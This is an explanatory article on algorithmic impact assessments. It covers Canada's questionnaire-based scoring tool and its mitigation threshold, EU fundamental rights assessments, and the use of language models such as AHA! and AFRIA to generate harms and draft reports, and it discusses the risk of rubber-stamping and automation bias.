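# Automated algorithmic impact assessments and the risk of rubber-stamping

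## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and which steps can be automated

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of whom an algorithmic system may harm, how, and what the responsible organisation will do about it. Organisations normally carry it out before deployment, while they can still change or drop the system. The systems assessed sort and score people by ranking job applicants, flagging benefit claims for a fraud check, or estimating whether a borrower will repay. *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reduces the assessment to asking for whom the system could fail.

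Several related assessments have overlapping names and methods. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) covers only the risks of handling personal data. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has its own version, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), set out in Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, is much wider. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the Act identifies. An employer that buys software to screen applicants would use a DPIA to settle how long it may keep their CVs and who may see them. In a FRIA, it would also have to consider whether the software turns away older people. The Act will require a FRIA from certain "deployers", meaning organisations that use a high-risk system rather than develop it: public authorities, companies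 that provide public services, and banks and insurers that score credit or set premiums.

### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and report the result in an Environmental Impact Statement. Privacy, data protection and human rights assessments adapted this method. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from the AI Now Institute, then applied it to automated decision systems in public agencies.

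Under the proposal, an agency would publish its own definition of an automated decision system, list the systems it had or wanted, and assess each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected. The public would comment before the agency committed itself. Outside researchers would get access once the system was running, and people who thought the assessment deficient could challenge it before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the process regularly, for example every two years. According to the proposal, DPIAs had neither publication nor outside review built in. The proposal also warned that, without oversight, its own form of assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

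The number of assessment methods grew quickly after that. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 38 distinct methods by 2021, with no consensus on what an assessment should contain. Template designers seldom published evaluations of their work, so there is little evidence on which formats work.

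### The steps, followed through one case

A city government that receives far more applications for clerical jobs than its personnel office can read might want to buy software that scores every application and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities, describes what the city should do. A companion training module, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, summarises the guide's five phases: planning and scoping, assessing and mitigating impacts, the deployment decision with public reporting, monitoring and review, and a consultation that runs through all the others.

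The city begins by describing what the software reads, which past hiring decisions it was trained on, who sees the score, and whether anyone opens the applications below the cut-off. Reisman and colleagues insisted that this description also cover the people who use the software, because bias can enter through the way officials interpret its output. A system in which recruiters treat the score as a hint is different from one in which they use it as a cut-off, even if the software is the same.

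The next step is to list the people affected. The list has to separate applicants into groups that the software may treat differently, such as older applicants, disabled applicants, people with foreign qualifications and people with career gaps. Such lists tend to reflect the dominant group. Reisman and colleagues give the example of a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, where environmental assessors failed to anticipate that construction would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement.

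ECNL recommends using scenarios to identify harms. In a scenario for the city, a woman might return to work after six years of caring for a parent. The software gives her a low score because it learned from past hires with unbroken careers, and no recruiter opens her application. Reisman and colleagues call this loss of an opportunity an allocative harm. They also want agencies to look for representational harms, in which a system reinforces the subordination of a group. For example, screening software might label applicants with a foreign accent "poor communicators".

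The city then rates each harm for severity and likelihood. The harm to the returning carer is severe because she will probably never learn why she failed and so cannot contest the result. Its likelihood depends on facts the city could look up, such as how many of its past hires had a career gap.

Mitigations follow from the ratings. According to ECNL, weak assessments offer staff training and awareness or rely on the supplier's assurances, while strong ones name a specific safeguard, the person responsible for it, the resources it needs and a way to check it. The city might remove the length of career gaps from the data and have a named recruiter read fifty randomly chosen rejected applications a month. It should also consider less intrusive options, including buying no software.

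At sign-off, someone with authority decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The ECNL guide says the purpose of the assessment is to inform the decision to deploy, so a document that only justifies the decision afterwards is inadequate. If the city has already signed the contract, the head of personnel can no longer refuse the system at a bearable cost, which is why the AI Now proposal put the assessment before the purchase.

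The city then publishes a summary, which the AI Act requires of public authorities but not of banks and insurers. Finally, it revises the assessment when circumstances change, for instance when the supplier retrains the software or the city starts using it for jobs in social care as well.

Consultation takes the most work to do well of all ECNL's phases, and the Act encourages but does not require it. *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a toolkit that the New York research institute Data & Society developed over 18 months of pilots, shows the work involved. The assessor draws up an outreach plan, holds one session with each affected group to explain AI and another to hear its hopes and concerns about the system, then writes a report, ideally a public one, and shares it with the participants.

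### Why the document alone is not enough

A city could take all these steps and still harm the people on its list. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, with one argument about power and another about measurement.

Metcalf and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom accountability requires an actor who gives an account, a forum that judges it, a structured relationship between the two, criteria for the account, and consequences. Environmental assessment in the United States has these parts because the developer is separate from the regulator, which can demand changes. In a privacy impact assessment (PIA), the agency assesses its own privacy impacts and then declares the assessment adequate. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an organisation acting as its own forum gradually comes to define what the rule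 requires, and may end up recording only that an assessment took place.

An "impact" is a measurable stand-in for harm that assessors construct rather than observe directly. For example, an environmental assessment records the level of a pollutant in a river, while the harm is the illness of someone who drank the water. The impacts in an assessment can differ greatly from the harms they are meant to represent. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar. The report listed impacts on rights such as security and privacy, but according to Metcalf and colleagues, it left out the refugee crisis that critics accused the platform of contributing to.

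*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Kozlowska, 2021) gives a simpler example, in which a company decides that its model's results should differ by no more than 10% between demographic groups. The city could adopt such a limit for its hiring software, meet it, and report the figure correctly in its assessment, but the figure would not show that the returning carer still gets no interview. If neighbouring employers license the same product, she would get none from them either.

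The city also cannot use further assessments to settle whether it has found every harm. It would judge the first assessment by the harms that assessment detected, but it would need another assessment to know which harms there were to detect. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress. They propose resolving it through agreement within a legitimate forum that includes several kinds of expertise and the people affected, who often know the harms best.

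This argument rests on comparative history and a few cases, not on measurements of whether assessments with a strong forum prevent more harm than those without one. Some of the supporting material even suggests that looser pressure can work. Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including the commander-in-chief's, after the assessment and a public outcry. Facial recognition products that outside researchers had publicly audited were later less biased than products they had not audited. But outsiders can seldom see a system's design and have no right to an answer, so such results depend on publicity. The AI Act provides part of a forum, because deployers must notify an authority of the results and people can complain to that authority. But the city does not need the authority's approval and need not wait for a reply.

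### What organisations automate, and why

This work is slow. The Bipartisan Policy Center lists cost and time among the main shortcomings of impact assessments, and Reisman and colleagues worried that outside review would become an unfunded burden on researchers and communities.

The number of assessments adds to the cost. A city that reviews sixty systems on a two-year cycle must complete thirty assessments a year, not counting any prompted by software updates. A technology company that changes its products weekly has many more to complete.

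Expertise is scarce as well. Environmental assessments employ biologists, chemists, archaeologists and ethnographers, and few personnel offices have anything comparable. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or mitigate its risks systematically. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* (2025), the finding is based on 38 interviews in five countries, so it shows that the difficulty exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. Bogucka and colleagues report that developers, too, often struggle even to begin an assessment.

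Three kinds of automation respond to these pressures. In rule-based scoring, people fix in advance how many points each answer to a questionnaire earns, and software adds the points and converts the total into a risk level, so the same answers always give the same level. Canada's federal government uses such a tool. In assisted drafting, a language model (software that generates text in response to instructions) suggests possible harms, mitigations or whole passages, and a person edits and signs the assessment. In automatic clearance, a system decides that a case may proceed, with or without conditions, and no person reviews the case by default. Meta has such a system for product risk reviews.

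The table places them on the city's steps.

| Step | Kind of automation | What it could do for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Assisted drafting | Turn the supplier's manual into a description |
| List the people affected | Assisted drafting | Propose groups of applicants |
| Identify harms | Assisted drafting | Write scenarios for each group |
| Rate severity and likelihood | Rule-based scoring | Convert answers into a risk level |
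| Choose mitigations | Assisted drafting, rule-based scoring | Suggest safeguards; attach compulsory ones to a risk level |
| Sign off | Automatic clearance | Let a low-risk purchase proceed with no official reading the file |
| Publish | Assisted drafting | Write the plain-language summary |
| Revise | All three | Redraft and rescore after an update, and clear it if the level has not risen |

These kinds of automation are easy to combine. A language model can fill in the questionnaire, the scoring rules can turn its answers into a low rating, and the rating can trigger clearance, all without anyone in the city considering the case. The table has no row for consultation, because having a model write what a returning carer might say is not the same as hearing from her.

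Both parts of Metcalf and colleagues' argument apply to automation. A scoring rule can count only the impacts that its designers turned into questions, and automatic clearance removes the person who might have acted as an internal forum.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping means approving an output without the scrutiny that could have led to its rejection. The head of personnel rubber-stamps the city's assessment if she signs it after reading only the line that rates the risk as "low". This is true even if the rating is right, because she would have signed a wrong one too. People can also rubber-stamp work that involves no computer, as when an official signs a colleague's report because the contract is already in force.

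Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, is one cause of rubber-stamping. A personnel officer shows this bias if she would question a junior colleague who wrote that hiring software "poses no significant risk to disabled applicants" but accepts the same sentence from a language model she has no reason to think more reliable. Frequent agreement does not prove bias, because a careful reviewer will accept nearly all the drafts if they are nearly always right.

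The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is accepting something wrong in the system's output. For example, the officer approves a draft stating that the software does not use age, when the software uses the year each applicant left school. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system's output leaves it out. For example, the draft covers sex, ethnic origin and disability at length but omits career gaps, and the officer checks every paragraph, finds each one accurate, and signs.

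The second mistake is harder to catch. Anyone can find the false statement about age by comparing it with the supplier's documentation, but the officer will notice that carers are missing only if she thinks of them herself.

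## Scoring risk from a questionnaire

Since 2019, a Canadian federal directive has governed how departments use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a visa. Before using such a system, a department must fill in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool. The tool uses rules to score the answers and place the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. The department must publish the results.

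The tool's licence lets anyone reuse it, so the city with the hiring software could run its own assessment through it.

### How the points become a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated 28 May 2026, lists 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. Answers to the risk questions add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169 points, and answers to the mitigation questions add up to a separate score of at most 77. The designers weighted each question by how much risk it adds or removes.

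| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automation, people served) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who developed it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (explainability, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (what kind of decision it supports) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, source, security) | 16 | 55 |
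| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

These weights are policy choices. Data counts for slightly more than impact, even though the impact area contains the questions about what could happen to people. A system that scored the maximum for decision and impact but nothing in the other four areas would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which the tool classes as "moderate impact". A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points elsewhere too. But whenever area scores are added together, low scores in some areas can keep the total down despite high scores in others.

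The tool then adjusts the raw score for mitigation. With R for the raw impact score and M for the mitigation score, the rule is:

- If M is below 80% of its maximum, the current score is R.
- If M is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score is R × 0.85.

The tool converts the current score to a percentage of the maximum, which determines the level. The table lists the levels alongside the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

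| Level | Score | Expert peer review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A person | Deputy head |
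| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A person | Treasury Board |

Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. A November 2024 draft, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed a public notice even at Level I, approval by an assistant deputy minister at the two lower levels, and a record of every time staff overrode the system. It kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at Level III and above.

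### A worked example at the threshold

Suppose the city's hiring software has a raw score of about 91 out of 169 points, or 54%, which puts it in Level III. The city then counts 61 out of 77 mitigation points, or 79%, so the deduction does not apply and the software stays in Level III.

With one more mitigation point, the city has 62 of 77, just over 80%. The current score becomes 54 × 0.85 = 45.9%, and the software drops to Level II. (The official wording, "15% is deducted", could also mean 15 percentage points. That would give 39%, which is Level II as well.)

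Under the 2023 duties, a recruiter has to make the final decision on each applicant at Level III, and the city's most senior official has to approve the system. At Level II, the software may reject applicants on its own, and the directive requires no special approval. The point that moves the system from Level III to Level II could come from a better answer about something unrelated to recruiters, such as how the city de-identifies personal data.

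The threshold therefore gives the person filling in the form a reason to work backwards from 80%. An official with 61 points has a strong reason to look for one more answer she can improve, and the quickest way is to add the easiest measure or interpret an existing one as generously as possible. An official with 62 points gains nothing from a further safeguard. An official with 30 points who can realistically reach only 50 also gains nothing, because the score gives no partial credit.

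The strength of the temptation depends on the raw score, because the deduction lowers the level only for systems a little above a boundary (roughly 26–29%, 51–58% and 76–88%). A department whose system scores 54% has much to gain from the extra point, while a system that scores 65% would remain at Level III with or without the deduction.

Departments can also adjust their answers, because the Secretariat tells them to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The first result shows a team how far it is from a lower level. This is partly intentional, because early results are meant to guide the choice of safeguards. If the city reaches 80% by testing the software on applicants with career gaps, the incentive has done some good. But a team can earn the same points just by describing its existing practice more favourably.

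The formula gives consultation only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department with full marks for every other measure and none for consultation would still have 67 points, or 87%. The city could therefore get the whole deduction without speaking to any returning carers.

Under the instructions, an official who does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an uncertain safeguard earns little credit, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. A city that does not know whether the supplier's model keeps learning after installation records less risk than a city that asked and found out that it does. The instructions also say that every question should have an answer and that departments should be ready to supply evidence on request, but a city can still get a lower risk score by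 not asking.

### Who checks the answers

The main check on the answers is peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to begin by comparing the answers with the available evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Their report must include a statement validating the level. The guide suggests allowing one to three months and lists the documents a department should provide, including bias tests and source code.

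As written, this is a serious procedure. A reviewer with the supplier's documentation could discover that the city's claim about age is false, or ask why there are no figures on career gaps. The guide also recommends including a reviewer from an affected group, though only where possible. The city might not think of this itself.

But peer review is required only from Level II upward, so a department's own answers determine whether an outside expert checks them. A department that badly understated the risks of a harmful system could land in Level I and avoid peer review, just as one that honestly assessed a trivial system would. Privacy officials should still see the form before publication, legal staff have to advise on the project, and the Secretariat oversees compliance, but none of them has to test each answer against the evidence, as a peer reviewer does.

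The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29 to a machine-learning system that helps manage the workload on employment insurance claims. The current score is also 30, so the system earned no deduction, but 30 points was already low enough for Level I. For this low score, the document lists "None" under the requirements for peer review, notice and gender-based analysis (a study of how a project affects different groups of people).

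That rating may be correct, since ordering a queue is usually less serious than refusing a claim. But the order also determines who waits, and readers of the published form have only the department's own description to judge how much the wait matters.

Even where peer review applies, the department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and may decline their recommendations if it gives its reasons. The final report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program that will use the system. In the terms that Metcalf and colleagues borrow from Bovens, the reviewer can judge the department's account but cannot impose consequences. Publication lets the public read the review, although a department may publish only a plain-language summary when security, privacy or intellectual property limits what it can disclose.

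### What is known about the published assessments

Evidence about Canadian practice is better on how many assessments departments have published than on whether the answers are true.

Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written early in the life of the directive, reports that the *Globe and Mail* found departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Some years later, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18. The government's public AI register now documents 409 systems. These counts don't give a rate of non-compliance, because the register and the directive have different scopes. The directive covers only systems in use that make or support an administrative decision about a client, which would exclude an internal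 translation tool, for example. But the gap is wide enough that someone should explain it system by system.

The timing of publication has also caused concern, since a late assessment cannot inform the decision to launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a staff consultation paper rather than an official position, lists the timing of release among the directive's challenges and risks. The 2023 text requires departments to release the final results before the system goes into production. This makes lateness easy to identify by comparing the two dates, but the rule does not show how often departments have been late.

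The evidence on the assessments' completeness and accuracy is mostly opinion. In the consultation for the same review, participants asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to improve the quality of the published assessments and make them easier to find. They also wanted more user-friendly questions, stronger oversight, and a study of whether the existing requirements work. These requests suggest that people who had used or read the assessments were dissatisfied, but they do not show what share of answers was missing or wrong. To find that out, an auditor would have to sample published forms, inspect the systems they describe, and rescore each form.

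Such an audit would also have to distinguish facts from plans. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study that used the Canadian tool and forms from the United States government and Microsoft. It mentions a privacy section that asks whether users intend to complete a separate privacy impact assessment. A department could truthfully answer yes and never complete one.

### Assessments that software can read

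The Canadian tool treats each answer only as a number of points. After the city's official selects an option about personal data, the software cannot identify which data she meant or connect them to a group of applicants. A machine-readable assessment instead stores the content of the answers in a form that other programs can process.

Tytti Rintamäki and Harshvardhan Pandit propose such a form in *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*. In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The city's assessment would become a set of linked statements, such as "the screening software serves the purpose of recruitment", "recruitment affects applicants" and "the software uses employment history". Because every term has a fixed definition, a program can check whether an entry is missing, find every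 assessment that involves employment history, or pass the information to another program. Rintamäki and Pandit build on the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of terms for describing how organisations handle personal data.

Their companion paper, *Towards an Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, covers the overlap between the DPIA and the FRIA, both of which the city may have to complete. Rintamäki and Pandit compare the information each requires, identify where DPIA answers can be reused, and divide the FRIA into steps where a tool could help. The proposal responds to the AI Act's call for a questionnaire template with an automated tool to help deployers.

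The table applies the idea to the city, in the order in which Article 27 sets out the work.

| Stage | What software could infer or copy | What the city must supply or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the duty | A public authority using high-risk recruitment software needs a FRIA | Whether the recorded use matches the real one |
| Describe the use | Purpose and types of data, copied from the DPIA | How recruiters use the score, for how long and how often |
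| List the people affected | Groups already named in the DPIA | Groups that the DPIA left out |
| Identify risks | Rights that the vocabulary links to recruitment, such as non-discrimination | Whether and how the software harms a given group, and how badly |
| Choose measures | A warning that a listed risk has no measure against it | Whether the measure would work |
| Notify and update | A completed form for the authority; an alert when a recorded fact changes | Whether to deploy, and whether a change matters |

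In every automatic inference, the software applies a rule that one person wrote to facts that another person entered. It can infer that the city needs a FRIA from the entries "public authority" and "recruitment", but not that the returning carer will get a low score, because no entry mentions her and no rule connects career gaps to carers. A person has to think of her case first, or a language model has to suggest it.

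Copying answers from a DPIA saves work and prevents contradictions, such as two documents that give different purposes for the same software, but it also copies omissions. The list of affected people in the city's DPIA may be adequate for data protection and still leave out carers. If that list is already filled in when the official reaches it in the FRIA, she has less reason to ask who is missing. A tool could reduce this risk by marking each copied answer with its origin and prompting the official to add at least one group before she proceeds.

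Rintamäki and Pandit argue for their design from its logic, not from trials in which deployers found more harms with it than without it.

### How much weight a score can bear

Rule-based methods have an advantage over a reviewer's unaided impression because they are repeatable. An official who likes the supplier can lower a system's level only by changing an answer, which leaves a trace in the published form. The results page also explains why the system received its level.

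Because the government publishes the maximum scores and the instructions, outsiders can also work out that departments can meet the 80% rule without consultation, and that an unknown risk counts as a low one. If a ministry relied on private conversations between experts, its habits might be worse and no one outside would know. The Secretariat could quickly fix both defects by giving credit for mitigation in smaller steps, requiring a minimum score for consultation, and treating an unknown risk as high until the department finds the answer.

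However, the scoring is repeatable only once someone has chosen the answers. Two officials may understand the same system differently, and the one who wants it approved usually fills in the form, answering questions that other people wrote earlier. The Canadian questionnaire covers economic interests, reversibility and effects on people with different personal characteristics, so an official could record effects on returning carers if she had already thought of them. Otherwise, she could answer every question in good faith without considering them.

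The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in an earlier version to 65 and 41 now. The added questions make the form more thorough but also make scores harder to compare over time, because an unchanged system might get a different percentage under the new form than it did under the old one.

The score itself can cause problems. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar, criticised the tool early on for relying on a questionnaire and for producing a score that is open to interpretation, Research Money reported. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, warns more generally that ratings from AI governance tools can create new risks when people misread them, especially if the documentation is poor.

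The city's 45.9% is the share of available points that remains after one official chose her answers, the designers' weights converted them into points, and a rule took off 15%. The decimal place suggests a precision that none of those steps has. The figure is easy to misread as a 45.9% chance of harm, or as the share of applicants who will be harmed. If the head of personnel receives only the words "Level II, moderate impact", she can't even see the arithmetic, and she may mistake a summary of her own staff's answers for a finding about the software.

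## Generating harms and drafting reports with language models

Unlike a scoring form, a language model can list possible affected groups and kinds of harm that nobody in the personnel office has mentioned. A person still has to edit and sign the draft report, and how much work that takes depends on the draft's flaws.

### How the harm matrix works

One method uses a grid that pairs the people a system affects with the ways it can fail, and a language model describes what could go wrong in each cell. The grid is a version of the ethical matrix, a tool developed for thinking through biotechnology in food production. Groups usually fill in the matrix by discussion, but *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) automated most of that work with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

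The user provides a short description of the system. The model then lists the stakeholders, and each one becomes a row. For hiring software, the direct stakeholders include the applicant and the hiring manager. The indirect ones include the applicant's family and future applicants. Buçinca and colleagues wrote the hiring list themselves, gave it to the model as an example, and corrected the lists it produced for other systems.

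Each column is a kind of failure. The software can rate an unqualified applicant as qualified (a false positive) or a qualified applicant as unqualified (a false negative). AHA! combines this distinction with three others: whether the error happens once or repeatedly, whether it is egregious, and whether the prompt specifies a type of harm, such as financial strain. These four two-way choices give 16 columns.

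For each cell, the software generates the beginning of a short story, called a vignette, that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place and breaks off at "you may be harmed because". The language model and crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, then complete it. Crowd workers engaged more deeply with stories about "you" than with stories about a named character. When a story left out what would happen with the system's output, both the workers and GPT-3 wrote about ways to misuse the system instead of the consequences of its errors.

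Because Buçinca and colleagues did not publish their code or prompts, Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) built an open reconstruction called AFRIA, described in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*. It omits the crowd workers and can add to each cell the fundamental rights affected, possible mitigations, and ratings of severity and likelihood.

### One cell, from story to rating

AFRIA's prompts are public, so a reader can follow one cell for the city's hiring software, in the row "applicant" and the column "false negative". The right-hand column of the table gives invented replies of the kind the prompts are designed to produce.

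| Step | What the prompt requests | What the model might return |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Direct and indirect stakeholders, with the user's list as inspiration | Applicants, recruiters, applicants' families, residents who rely on city services |
| Story | How an applicant may experience a false negative, told to "you" | You have years of clerical experience, but the software scores you as unsuitable and no recruiter opens your application |
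| Harm | A summary of the story that specifies the harm | You lose the chance of an interview and the income from the job, and you start to doubt your abilities |
| Right | Rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that the harm affects, for this stakeholder only | The right to work |
| Mitigation | Measures against the harm | A recruiter reads a sample of the rejected applications |
| Severity | An assessment in words, then a level: low, medium, high or very high | High |
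| Likelihood | A level on the same scale, then a statement of confidence | High |

Each step uses the output of an earlier one, so a story that makes no sense makes the harm, the right and the ratings based on it unreliable. The software also has no information about the city beyond what the official typed in at the start.

The harm in this cell is real, but it could happen to any applicant. Returning carers appear only if the model happens to give its imaginary applicant a career gap, or if someone adds them as a separate row. An official who adds "people returning to work after caring for a relative" would get a full set of cells about them if the model keeps that group. AFRIA prompts the model to take inspiration from the user's list and include the relevant stakeholders, so the model could drop a group that the official entered. The city would need to compare the model's list with the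 official's before continuing.

The columns also miss some harms because they describe only malfunctions. Suppose the city trains its software to predict who will stay in the job for five years, and carers leave somewhat sooner on average. A carer's low score might then be statistically accurate but still unfair, and no column for errors would include it. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover harm from intended uses, and give the example of software that claims to predict criminality from someone's appearance.

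### What AHA! produced

Buçinca and colleagues applied AHA! to five hypothetical systems for screening job applicants, assessing loan applications, moderating online content, monitoring employees' messages and diagnosing disease. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers produced 4,113 descriptions of harm. The researchers read them all and judged 93% meaningful, which meant that they made sense, fitted the scenario and named an actual harm. The crowd workers wrote 63% of the rest, even though the researchers had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the responses to each task.

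The generated harms also varied with the system. Those for hiring and loans were mostly lost opportunities and resources, while those for the two systems that policed messages included more legal and reputational damage. This suggests that the method did more than repeat a stock list of AI risks.

Whether the error was a false positive or a false negative clearly changed the mix of harms in three of the five scenarios, but whether it was repeated or egregious made no significant difference in any of them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stronger wording might have brought out a difference. If there is none, a city could drop the repeated and egregious distinctions and cut its sixteen columns to four.

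The model and the crowd complemented each other. In the hiring scenario, the crowd's lists covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3's covered 10.9, but together they covered 13.6. Across all five scenarios, GPT-3's answers dealt more with lost opportunities and well-being, while the crowd's dealt more with reputations and demeaning portrayals of groups. A city that used only the model would miss some of the harms that paid crowd workers identified.

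The 93% figure measures how much of the output made sense, not how many of the possible harms it covered. A list of a hundred sensible harms would score 100% even if it left out carers. To measure omissions, the researchers would have needed a complete list of harms for comparison, the difficulty that Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress.

Interviews with nine responsible-AI professionals, seven of them from one large technology company, give some indirect evidence on omissions. Each brainstormed harms for a scenario before seeing AHA!'s list, and all nine then found sensible harms on the list that they thought they would have missed. One had not considered the stress on content moderators, and another said it is easy to forget the other applicants in a hiring scenario. These are people's own estimates, made in interviews of about 50 minutes, but the interviewees knew the work.

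The professionals disagreed about when to use such a tool. Some wanted it to give untrained product teams a starting point. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first, and feared that teams would otherwise paste in the generated harms or tick off items in a ready-made framework. Buçinca and colleagues mostly side with the second group. They recommend AHA! as a secondary check and advise against relying on it alone to fill in an assessment.

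Another worry was the amount of reading. The 4,113 descriptions come to more than 800 per scenario, and at a minute each, an official would need almost fourteen hours to read those for a single scenario. One professional pointed out that the main work might become filtering the list for harms that a team could act on. An official with only an afternoon would have to skim, and might miss a harm she had not thought of.

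### AFRIA's trouble with rights

By the time Zhang and colleagues built AFRIA, OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3 behind AHA!, so they used the suggested replacement, GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran the same five scenarios and generated 2,189 cells. Of the cells that began with a sensible story, 93.7% contained a meaningful harm, almost the same as AHA!'s result without any crowd workers.

That percentage excludes the 9.1% of cells in which the story had failed. If we include them, about 85% of the cells (0.909 × 0.937) were usable, so an official would find a fault in roughly one cell in seven. Some faults are easy to spot. In one cell, an employee who had received toxic emails was supposedly harmed because the system failed to detect her own toxic language.

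The results for fundamental rights were much worse. Zhang and colleagues generated 168 rights cells, and only 58.2% of those with a sensible story named a right that the system affected. The share falls to about 53% when failed stories are included. The sample is small, but the gap of 35 percentage points between harms and rights is too large to be due to chance.

The model sometimes assigned a right to the wrong person. For instance, it listed the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination as affected, when its explanation described discrimination against applicants. It also gave rights the wrong names, as when it described the right to health but called it the right to life. Some of the rights it named were outside the Universal Declaration, although the prompt was limited to rights in that document.

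The gap may arise because describing harms takes only everyday language, while identifying rights requires a legal category and the correct holder. Errors about rights are a serious weakness in a tool for FRIAs, which exist to assess effects on those rights. They are also hard for the person signing to correct. A personnel officer can tell that a story about an employee's emails is confused, but she may not notice that a paragraph about health has the wrong legal label. Zhang and colleagues counted mislabelled rights as failures because deployers might use AFRIA without a lawyer at hand.

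They also tried to have the model sort the harms and rights it had generated into categories, but this failed and they coded everything by hand. Asking the same model to check its list of rights might therefore not have helped much.

### Why a rating that never varies cannot set priorities

Zhang and colleagues looked only briefly at AFRIA's remaining outputs. The mitigations mostly made sense, but the severity and likelihood ratings did not work because the model rated almost every harm high on both.

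Organisations rate harms to decide which to deal with first, often by multiplying severity by likelihood. If every harm has the same severity and likelihood, the whole list is tied. Suppose the city has forty harms and money for three safeguards, and "carers never reach an interview" and "recruiters spend ten minutes longer on each vacancy" are both rated high. The head of personnel must then decide on other grounds, and the cheapest safeguards are an obvious choice.

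A four-level scale can carry up to two bits of information about each harm, but it carries none if every answer is "high", because anyone could predict the answer without reading the case.

If a high rating triggered extra approvals, as the upper levels of the Canadian tool do, rating everything high would mean every system needed them. Staff would soon learn to discount the rating, even though overrating may seem like the cautious mistake.

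The prompts probably contributed to the problem. Before the model rates a harm, the earlier steps have turned it into a story in which the harm has already happened. The model also rates each harm separately, so it never has to compare two harms. It has no figures on which to base a likelihood, because AFRIA's prompt does not call for facts such as the number of past hires with career gaps. A better design might supply these facts and have the model rank harms against each other.

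Severity would remain difficult even then, because people disagree about it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes an attempt to make a language model reproduce lay people's ratings of scenarios about AI's effects on society. Six or seven people rated each of 234 scenarios for severity, magnitude and plausibility. Their ratings varied too much to be a good target for the model, and the researchers collected a larger set of ratings for the three types of impact they later studied. A newer model might well spread its ratings out more, but it would still have to follow someone's view of severity. One of the professionals who tried AHA! asked whose values a severity score would reflect, and Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating that decision.

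### Building the list interactively

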